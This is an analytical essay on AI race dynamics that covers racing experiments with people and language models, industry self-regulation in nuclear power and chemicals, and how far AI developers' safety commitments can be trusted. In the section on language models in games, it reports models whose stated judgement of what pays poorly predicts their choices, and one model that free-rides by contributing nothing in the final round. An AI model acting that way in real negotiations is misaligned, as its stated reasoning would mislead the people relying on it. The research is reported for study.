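Mutual restraint is better for both players only when the maximum risk is above about 13 percent. In the 10 percent treatment, neither player would have preferred mutual restraint, so two players who raced throughout were not failing to cooperate. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51 percent, and none of the three treatments fell in that range.

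These payoffs make the first failed prediction more surprising. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent cuts the trust threshold from 68 to 3 percent, yet people raced just as often. They may not have thought about the payoffs of the whole race.

They may also have noticed a better strategy than always racing. Against a rival who never raced, a player could race once in nine rounds and win by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player could expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for never racing. The thresholds in the table apply only to players who stick to one choice, and players in every treatment had an incentive to edge ahead.

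The risk also fell only on the winner, who lost everything if a setback occurred. A player who expected to lose could therefore race without risk and earn an extra 1.4 points per round, whatever the rival did. When the maximum risk was 90 percent and the rival always raced, a player earned 16.6 points by finishing half a step behind but only 6.8 by tying.

A trailing AI developer has no such protection, because it can cause a disaster itself or suffer from one that the leader causes. The experiment is a better model of the risk that a rushed product will fail and ruin its maker than of a catastrophe that hurts everyone.

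### The rival's last move, falling behind and the first choice

After finding no support for either prediction, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The table uses their fullest regression. The last column shows what would happen to a player who otherwise had a 50% chance of racing.

| What had happened | Effect on the log-odds of racing | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
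| The rival raced in the previous round | +0.607 | 65% |
| The player was one step further behind | +0.296 | 57% |
| The player raced in the first round | +0.217 | 55% |

The first figure is for a player who had just chosen Safe and was about level with the rival. The second is for a round after both players had chosen Safe. The third falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

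The rival's last move has the largest effect, which fits earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where many people copy what the other player just did. But in the preregistered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be more inclined to race than others, the coefficient drops to 0.282 and falls just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both people liked to race. However, a pair may also race a lot because its members copy each other, and this regression would then understate the copying.

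The evidence that falling behind leads people to race is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is barely significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the first choice. It also applies mainly to players who had been holding back. Among players who had just raced, those further behind were, if anything, slightly less likely to race again. This is partly because racing puts a player ahead, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that led to it.

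A cautious reading is that people who hold back become somewhat more willing to race when their restraint is making them lose the lead. That would be bad news for a careful firm with close rivals. But the researchers found these patterns after seeing the data, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

### When everyone shares the danger

Economists who study climate change have run experiments in which a catastrophe hurts the whole group. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that fear of crossing a dangerous threshold can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which groups almost always avoid the catastrophe. This remained true when players did not know how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

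In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, the same researchers then tested how much uncertainty it takes to undermine collective action. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the design. Each group had ten players, and each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. Every chip paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15.

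In one treatment, players knew that the group needed 150 chips. In the others, they knew only a range in which every number was equally likely. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but the pledges were not binding.

The group could reach 150 only if some players bought expensive chips. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range 20 chips wide, one more chip within that range has a 1 in 20 chance of preventing the loss of €15, which is worth €0.75 to the buyer. Every chip also returns €0.05, bringing the total to €0.80, so a selfish player would not spend €1 on it. If the range is only ten chips wide, the same chip is worth €1.55.

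| Chips needed | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

By this calculation, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma when the range is wider than about 16 chips. An expensive chip is then still worth at least €2 to the group, but less than €1 to the person who pays for it. Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted such a dividing line, and their groups' success fell sharply around it.

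In that experiment, players bought chips only once. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether groups could recover if better information arrived halfway through a longer game. They put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40. Players could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90 percent of what they had left.

When groups knew that the threshold was $120, 90 percent reached it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, 30 percent contributed that much. Other groups began with the same range and received a warning after five rounds that narrowed it. Of these groups, 40 percent contributed at least $120 when the new range was $84 to $156, and 70 percent did when it was $108 to $132.

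The difference between 30 and 70 percent is not statistically significant with only ten groups per treatment, but the narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Even with that warning, only 20 percent of groups reached $132, or $22 per person, which would have made them completely safe.

AI firms resemble the groups that faced a wide range of possible thresholds. Nobody knows to within 10 percent how much safety work would prevent a disaster, or whether there is a sharp threshold. Research that narrows the uncertainty a little may therefore not increase cooperation. An agreed testing standard would give firms a definite target, but narrowly missing it would not make disaster certain, so the standard would need a penalty to have the same effect as a known threshold.

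Promises also become less reliable. Hurlstone and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with uncertain thresholds, players pledged less than their own proposals called for and then contributed less than they pledged. When the threshold was certain, proposals, pledges and contributions matched closely.

In the climate games, as in other public-goods games, a player who contributes less does not overtake anyone. Firms that compete for a lead would therefore probably succeed less often than the groups in these games, even when they understand the danger well.

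### Language models in the same race

Language models are cheaper to recruit than people, and they can play thousands of games. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play Domingos and Han's two-player race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano raced 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models raced between 73 and 83 percent of the time. People raced 56 percent of the time.

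GPT-5.4-nano looks like a good substitute for a human player on that measure, but its sequences of choices were quite different from people's. The researchers sorted the sequences using 11 common patterns, and people used every one. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them. GPT-5-nano followed one of three cautious patterns 95 percent of the time, and the two Claude models nearly always followed one of two patterns.

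Claude Opus 5 raced in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. This is close to the best that two players can do together if each sticks to one choice, because players who both race earn slightly more than players who both hold back at 10 percent and far less at 90 percent. In this respect, the model's choices fit the payoffs better than people's did.

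A model may make a sensible-looking choice without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to an eighth, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. The other seven models did not take this test and may have understood the game much better. The result is mainly a reason to check a model's arithmetic before interpreting its moves.

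Changing one sentence of the prompt had a large effect on how often some models raced. The researchers told these models that they were playing an executive with a particular appetite for risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of racing by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to racing.

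Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano raced 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. They ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and adding players changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

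### Language models in other games

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five language models in a game with a shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute over ten rounds towards a target of 120. If they miss it, they may lose everything they have left, and the researchers vary the probability of that loss from 0 to 100 percent. The group gains from reaching the target only if that probability is above 50 percent.

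Human groups in the original version of this game reached the target half of the time when the risk was 90 percent and never when it was 10 percent. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered stopped most of this waste.

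Three models could usually identify which strategy had the higher payoff at a given risk, but they hardly changed their contributions. A model's answer about whether cooperation is worthwhile may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do.

Groups of six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the shared target, because each copy contributed exactly its share. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed nothing in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups that had contributed more than needed could absorb the shortfall. A safety agreement among firms that relies on every member doing exactly its part would be just as fragile.

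Cobben and colleagues used many short games instead of one long one. Their benchmark, GT-HarmBench, turns AI risks into 1,535 scenarios in which two players each choose once. In one, two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The researchers had each of 15 models play against a copy of itself and counted how often the pair reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff. The models did so in 61 percent of all scenarios, in 47 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and in 57 percent of stag hunts. They differed widely in prisoner's dilemmas, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2 percent.

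The stories seem to have encouraged cooperation. When Cobben and colleagues removed them and showed only the payoffs, the models chose to race in about 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. Describing a trusted mediator who privately advises both players raised the overall score by 31 percentage points. Contracts and messages helped less, and they made outcomes worse in Chicken, where models that learned the other driver would swerve often drove straight on. The share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6 percent to 38 percent with contracts and 26 percent with messages. Theory predicts this danger of trust in Chicken, although the mediator, contracts and messages here were only text added to a prompt.

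### What carries over to companies

An experiment can change one incentive while holding the others fixed, which nobody can do with real AI firms. It can therefore show whether an incentive is strong enough to change behaviour, but not how often a company would cut its safety work. Participants in the race experiment had two minutes for each choice, played against an anonymous stranger and could win £2.

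Many people influence a company's decision. Investors may press for an earlier release, while lawyers may want more testing to avoid a lawsuit. A board may replace a chief executive for taking too many risks or for falling behind. These pressures conflict, so there is no good reason to assume that a company would be more or less careful than the average participant.

The findings on uncertain thresholds carry over best to firms, because they do not depend on traits specific to the participants. A firm that calculated its own interest perfectly would also refuse to pay €1 for a benefit of €0.80. Firms might even follow that logic more strictly than the participants did. In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, groups facing the widest range of possible thresholds contributed about $101, when self-interest alone would have produced about $11.

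The results on copying a rival are harder to apply to firms, because players in the race saw immediately whether the other had chosen Safe or Unsafe, while firms often have to guess how much testing a rival has done. Firms might therefore respond to a rival's carelessness late or not at all.

Using more knowledgeable players would help only partly. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about an AI race, participants act as the leaders of companies and states. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by the people who run the game, reports that players come mostly from the United States and Europe and are more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. The more confident players may not be more accurate. Even Americans find it hard to switch quickly between playing presidents from different parties. Someone who has never run an AI company may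 be just as unreliable when playing its chief executive.

Language models are worse stand-ins for firms than people are, because their choices vary so much between models and between prompts. But their behaviour would matter in its own right if companies let them negotiate with rivals or decide how much testing a product needs. Those companies would want to know whether their models respond to the size of the danger, and four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested barely did.

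## What self-regulation achieved in nuclear power and chemicals

Real companies have faced this problem with far more than £2 at stake. American nuclear operators and chemical makers each responded to a disaster by agreeing on safety standards among themselves. Researchers have studied the results, but firms were not randomly assigned to these schemes, so other changes could explain some of what followed.

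### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted stricter government rules, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

US nuclear utilities had a strong motive to regulate themselves. Electricity can come from other fuels, so another accident might have led the country to close every reactor. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes the head of Detroit Edison telling fellow chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee."

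Around 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. At the time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. About a third of a typical 20-person team were permanent inspectors. The rest were on loan from operators, some for up to two years and some for a single inspection of another company's plant. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site and then took another week or two to write and review its report.

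INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites get a 1, and 10 to 15 percent get a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain the grade on the spot. One chief executive called the system "management by embarrassment". A 5 leads to a shutdown, but INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s.

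Grades also affect insurance premiums, because the operators' mutual insurer sees them and charges top-rated sites less. A company that left INPO would have to arrange equally good oversight or risk losing its insurance, and no company had left when the commission reported.

Only the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a plant to close. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and reports serious problems at particular plants to it. The two worked together on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO began reporting pervasive safety problems in December 1984. Some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and stern letters, but the owner did too little. The NRC then ordered a shutdown, an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

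Embarrassment alone did not resolve the Peach Bottom case, which operators remember as proof of the power of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Resolving it took more than three years and a government order.

INPO originally sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, but inspectors softened their wording because chief executives were nervous about the consequences. INPO now sends each report only to the plant's owner. Its head told the drilling commission that this made discussions franker, but it also leaves the public unable to check INPO's work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

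### Whether nuclear plants became safer

American reactors produced less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and about 91 percent in 2010. This mainly measures reliability, but an unplanned shutdown can also be a sign of danger. Taylor and Wolak cite research showing that the risk of unplanned outages fell after Three Mile Island, most of all at the plants where it had been highest. The United States has had no comparable reactor accident since Three Mile Island.

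INPO may deserve only part of the credit. The NRC tightened its oversight at the same time. Mergers and management contracts brought more plants under experienced operators, and the number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012. Some state regulators also began to pay companies more for keeping their reactors running.

Researchers cannot easily separate these causes, because every operator belonged to INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this difficulty is common in industries with few firms. The same problem would arise if all the frontier AI developers joined a safety scheme at once.

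### What Responsible Care asked of chemical companies

The chemical industry is a better comparison for AI than nuclear power, because most chemical firms stayed outside the industry's self-regulation scheme. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between companies. The industry's American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a scheme called Responsible Care, which it required all its members to join.

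Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning, but set no targets for results. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could use less paper in its offices to meet the requirement to keep reducing waste.

Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was one reason for this approach, since it often limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

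### Whether members did better than non-members

King and Lenox studied the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. The 130 firms in the sample that belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 tended to be larger than the others, and dirtier for their size and type.

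After the programme began, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about 2. Members also improved more slowly than similar facilities, by 0.045 of a standard deviation a year.

This second gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. That test had little power because it relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore advise caution about claiming that membership made firms worse, but are more confident that it did not make them better.

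The main difficulty is that firms chose whether to join. If companies that found pollution hard to reduce were more likely to join, members would look worse than non-members even if the programme helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole company to join, but would not by itself make a Dow plant in Louisiana cleaner.

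An early version of the study, which used data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, estimated that the effect of membership was between 2 percent less air pollution per employee and 12 percent more. The final version, with 3,278 plants, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. The two versions differ on whether the programme did harm, but neither supports the claim that it reduced pollution.

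The results for accidents are much better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Membership prevented an estimated 2.99 such accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent.

That estimate assumes that pressure to cut pollution affected accidents only by leading firms to join the programme. This is debatable, because a company that rebuilds a plant to pollute less may also make it safer. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gives a smaller but still worthwhile reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

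Self-regulation may have worked better on accidents than on pollution because accidents hurt the firm more. An explosion destroys the firm's equipment and injures its staff, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If this explanation is right, AI firms that share safety methods would make more progress on failures that hurt their own business than on harms to outsiders.

The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one chemical firm's accident did to other firms rose after a major crisis and fell after the industry created its new institution. This protection, however, gave each firm less reason to worry about safety at the others.

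### What outside certification changed

The association responded to such criticism by saying it had changed the programme. A spokesman told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, members also had to hire independent auditors, who were to complete the first round of audits by the end of 2007.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

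A likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing goals but did not hold it to a particular level of emissions. An AI auditor who confirmed only that a developer had a safety process could make the same mistake.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that auditors now visit nearly 1,200 facilities and that hazardous air pollution has fallen by 6 percent since 2017. These figures cover only members, so they cannot show whether Responsible Care caused the decline.

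### Why the two schemes differed

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Shared downside | One accident could close every plant | One accident could damage every firm's reputation |
| Inspection | Visits by experts from INPO and other operators | Self-assessment, then outside audits from 2005 |
| Sanctions | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance | Expulsion, which the association had never used |
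| Regulator in the background | The NRC could act on INPO's warnings | No agency enforced the codes |
| Competition between members | Little at first | Considerable |

King and Lenox attribute the difference largely to sanctions, and suggest that informed outsiders may have to impose them. But nuclear power had the advantage in every row of the table, so we cannot tell from these two industries which advantage mattered most. The disappointing results of certification suggest only that auditing management systems adds little by itself.

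Competition is the biggest obstacle to applying the nuclear example to AI. Most of the operators that founded INPO were local monopolies whose prices the government set to cover their reasonable costs. They could not take customers from one another, so a company had low exposure if it spent heavily on safety and low advantage if it was careless. Firms in that position need very little trust in one another. An AI developer that slows down has no protected market and can lose customers to its rivals.

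About half of America's reactors later lost this protection when they passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Taylor and Wolak feared that high prices would tempt owners to keep running a reactor whose safety was in doubt. A reactor cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run, while the price in Texas reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Hausman found that safety improved after nuclear plants were sold. Writing for the LSE that year, Hausman suggested that owners became more careful because a long shutdown now cost them profits. But in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in this line of research. They found a much smaller effect, which was not significant in data from before 2008. Hausman responded in a 2019 comment.

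Neither side found that competition made reactors less safe. This is mildly encouraging for AI, but an AI developer that pauses, unlike a reactor that closes for a month, can't return to the same market. INPO and the NRC also continued to supervise the reactors.

Oil companies are closer to AI developers in some ways. The drilling commission warned that oil companies use varied and changing technologies, fear antitrust claims and would not want inspectors to reveal their secrets to competitors. INPO borrows inspectors from other operators, which would be especially hard to copy in AI because an engineer from a rival could learn how a developer trains its models. Permanent staff would therefore have to do most of the inspections.

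The commission still recommended a safety institute for oil, as long as it was separate from the industry's lobbying group. The same advice would make sense for the AI standards body that leading developers planned in 2026.

### Whether self-regulation mainly keeps the law away

Critics see such schemes as a way to avoid regulation. Michael Givel, cited by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used the chemical association's confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort meant to do this. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Irresponsible Care* describes it as an attempt to deflect criticism.

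Voluntary schemes can displace law, as one did with coal ash. After electric utilities offered their own plan for managing the toxic ash, the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

A scheme can work even if firms start it for selfish reasons. Fear of stricter rules can help, because it gives each firm a reason to press its rivals to comply. Responsible Care also did not stop new regulation. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that laws and regulations covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. These figures do not show whether the laws would have come sooner without the programme.

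The reply is strongest when the regulator stays active. But the Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the NRC of favouring the industry and leaving some high-priority safety issues unresolved for nearly 20 years. Taylor and Wolak report a related concern that the NRC leaves much of its oversight to INPO. A regulator that relies on the industry's inspectors could lose the expertise it needs to notice when they are too lenient.

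Neither industry provides much evidence that established firms used a safety body to shut out newcomers, which they could do by setting standards that only large companies can afford. Most of the chemical firms that King and Lenox studied operated outside Responsible Care. INPO has more power to exclude firms because insurance depends on its approval, but independent power producers still bought about half of the country's reactors.

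Nuclear power is a weak test, though, since nobody completed a new American plant between 1996 and 2012. AI has many more start-ups that a costly standard could keep out. INPO charges each company by the number of reactors it owns, and an AI body could charge small developers less.

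## Whether the firms have reason to trust one another

Nuclear operators could inspect one another's plants, but AI developers mostly have to judge their rivals by public promises, past conduct and a small amount of shared testing. Each developer needs to know whether its rivals would show restraint if it did, so a firm can deserve trust even if it would race against a rival that was racing.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

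In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no items. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the item described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

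OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 percent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that protects its models well but doesn't disclose this gets no credit. A company can also earn a point while doing other things that work against the same goal. Meta got credit for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Nobody knows how much of the credited work the companies would have done without the pledge.

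The items most useful to a rival are those a careless firm would probably fail. Every company reported what its models can do, which is also good advertising, so a rival can't use that item to tell which firms are careful. Suppose 70 percent of careful firms and 20 percent of careless ones would pass some expensive item. A rival that initially thought a firm equally likely to be careful or careless should be 78 percent confident that it is careful if it passes.

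Companies did poorly on the expensive items. They averaged only 17 percent on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three points available. (Wang and colleagues also give the average as 23 percent, but that is impossible given these scores.)

### The frameworks that followed the Seoul summit

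At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers promised to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and twelve have done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded these documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

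The grades apply to what the companies promised, and a firm with a low grade may behave better than its framework requires. But vague promises themselves make it harder for firms to trust one another. If a company says it "may consider" a pause, a rival cannot predict whether it will pause, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

Companies also rewrite their promises. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of the frameworks. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75 percent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The table adds up Zhu's counts for the larger developers and lists them beside the White House scores. It includes xAI, the Grok developer founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX.

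| Developer | White House score | Commitments weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| Google | 77% | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Meta | 67% | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 43 | 23 | 22 |

The totals are a poor way to rank the companies. Anthropic had more commitments to weaken, and its row covers two large rewrites but leaves out five revisions for which it published a marked-up text. The 75 percent figure also excludes new commitments, and if new commitments count as improvements, just under half of all the changes weakened the frameworks.

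How openly a company makes such changes may matter more to its rivals. Zhu compared each revision with the company's own account of it and found that 64 percent of the changes could not be identified from that account alone. The figure was 30 percent on a looser test that gave credit for naming the general type of commitment that had changed. Companies were more likely to leave out changes that weakened their commitments than changes that strengthened them. For example, OpenAI's first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second has only an optional clause on outside testing, and OpenAI's list of changes did not mention this change. xAI gave no account of any of its revisions.

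Claude models did the first round of coding and all the checks on it, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Anthropic makes Claude, so bias in the company's favour is an obvious worry, though the results are hardly favourable to Anthropic. The different Claude models agreed closely on which commitments had weakened and much less on which changes a company had announced, so the finding about weakened commitments is more reliable.

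California's SB 53 now gives these promises some legal force. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it can still lower its standards if it publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days. This makes secret violations riskier but does little to deter companies from openly weakening their commitments. It may also encourage them to promise less in the first place.

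### Promises that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made promises that refer explicitly to their competitors. The table gives the operative words.

| Source | When it applies | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" is close to building AGI first | To "stop competing with and start assisting this project" |
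| OpenAI's update to its Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" | "We may adjust our requirements" |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4: Anthropic leads | It has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to contain catastrophic risk, while the lead lasts |
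| The same policy: rivals are careful | It has "strong evidence that all competitors" at or near that level can contain the risk | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", with delays if needed |
| The same policy: a rival has a better safeguard | Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", though not necessarily with a delay |

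The charter's promise may no longer hold. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for a safer project. In the same document, OpenAI promised to be open about when, how and why its principles change. Yet the old charter was still on its website in June, so a competitor cannot tell which document OpenAI would follow. The clause on rivals' releases is more likely to be in force, because Zhu found no later version of the Preparedness Framework, and in 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

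Anthropic promised in its original policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn’t actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Firstpost. In its current policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if the careful ones paused. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened.

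This retreat should reduce trust less than it may seem to. A rival deciding whether to hold back wants to know whether Anthropic would do the same in return. It does not need Anthropic to hold back while other firms race. An unconditional promise to hold back could even tempt the rival to take the lead.

The greater worry is that Anthropic withdrew its promise when keeping it began to look burdensome, and could do the same again. Its board can approve a new policy and publish it the day it takes effect, so rivals might get no warning.

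Anthropic's two promises to delay also cover the easier cases. A firm with a big lead risks little by delaying, and a firm whose rivals are all careful can slow down without falling far behind. In the hard case, a close race with at least one careless rival, Anthropic promises only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. That is sensible in an assurance game, but it means the policy offers the least protection in the kind of race the firms now seem to be in.

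### How conditional promises can help or do harm

Conditional promises can sustain safety work once both firms are doing it, because a firm that cuts its own frees its rival to do the same. But they may not get that work started, because if each firm waits for strong evidence of the other's safety work, both can keep their promises while doing none. One firm has to go first and let the other see it.

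OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction, since it allows the company to lower its standards when another firm is careless. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. Under the clause's four conditions, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

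An example shows why the first two conditions matter most. Suppose two firms have safeguards of strength 10, and each will lower its own to half a point above what it believes the other's to be. If one firm drops to 6 and the other estimates this correctly, the other can drop to 6.5, and the decline stops. Now suppose both start at 10 again, but each underestimates the other by one point. The first firm thinks its rival is at 9 and moves to 9.5. The second then thinks the first is at 8.5 and moves to 9. The first moves to 8.5, and the decline continues, although each firm believes throughout that it is the more careful one.

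Confirming the facts would prevent the initial mistake, and announcing the adjustment would give the other firm a chance to correct it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests the same remedy for rivals who misread each other. The weak point is that OpenAI alone decides whether it has met its conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, and company leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice.

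Standards can also slip without any such clause. Stelling and colleagues note that several companies measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models. Once one company has released a model that helps amateurs make a weapon, a second model with the same ability adds little risk by this measure. Each company can then follow the least careful one and still report that it has added little risk.

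### A history of splits and lawsuits

Several of these firms were started by people who distrusted one of the others. Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, partly out of concern that Google would control advanced AI. Musk left its board in 2018 and later founded xAI. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic after disagreements about OpenAI's direction. People who leave because they think their employer is careless have reason to fear its success. They also know more than most outsiders about how it makes decisions, so their distrust may be well founded.

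Musk later sued OpenAI for $150 billion over its shift away from its original form, but a jury rejected the case in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Four weeks later, xAI lost a separate suit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. The judge found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take them (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). xAI may not amend its complaint and try again (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*).

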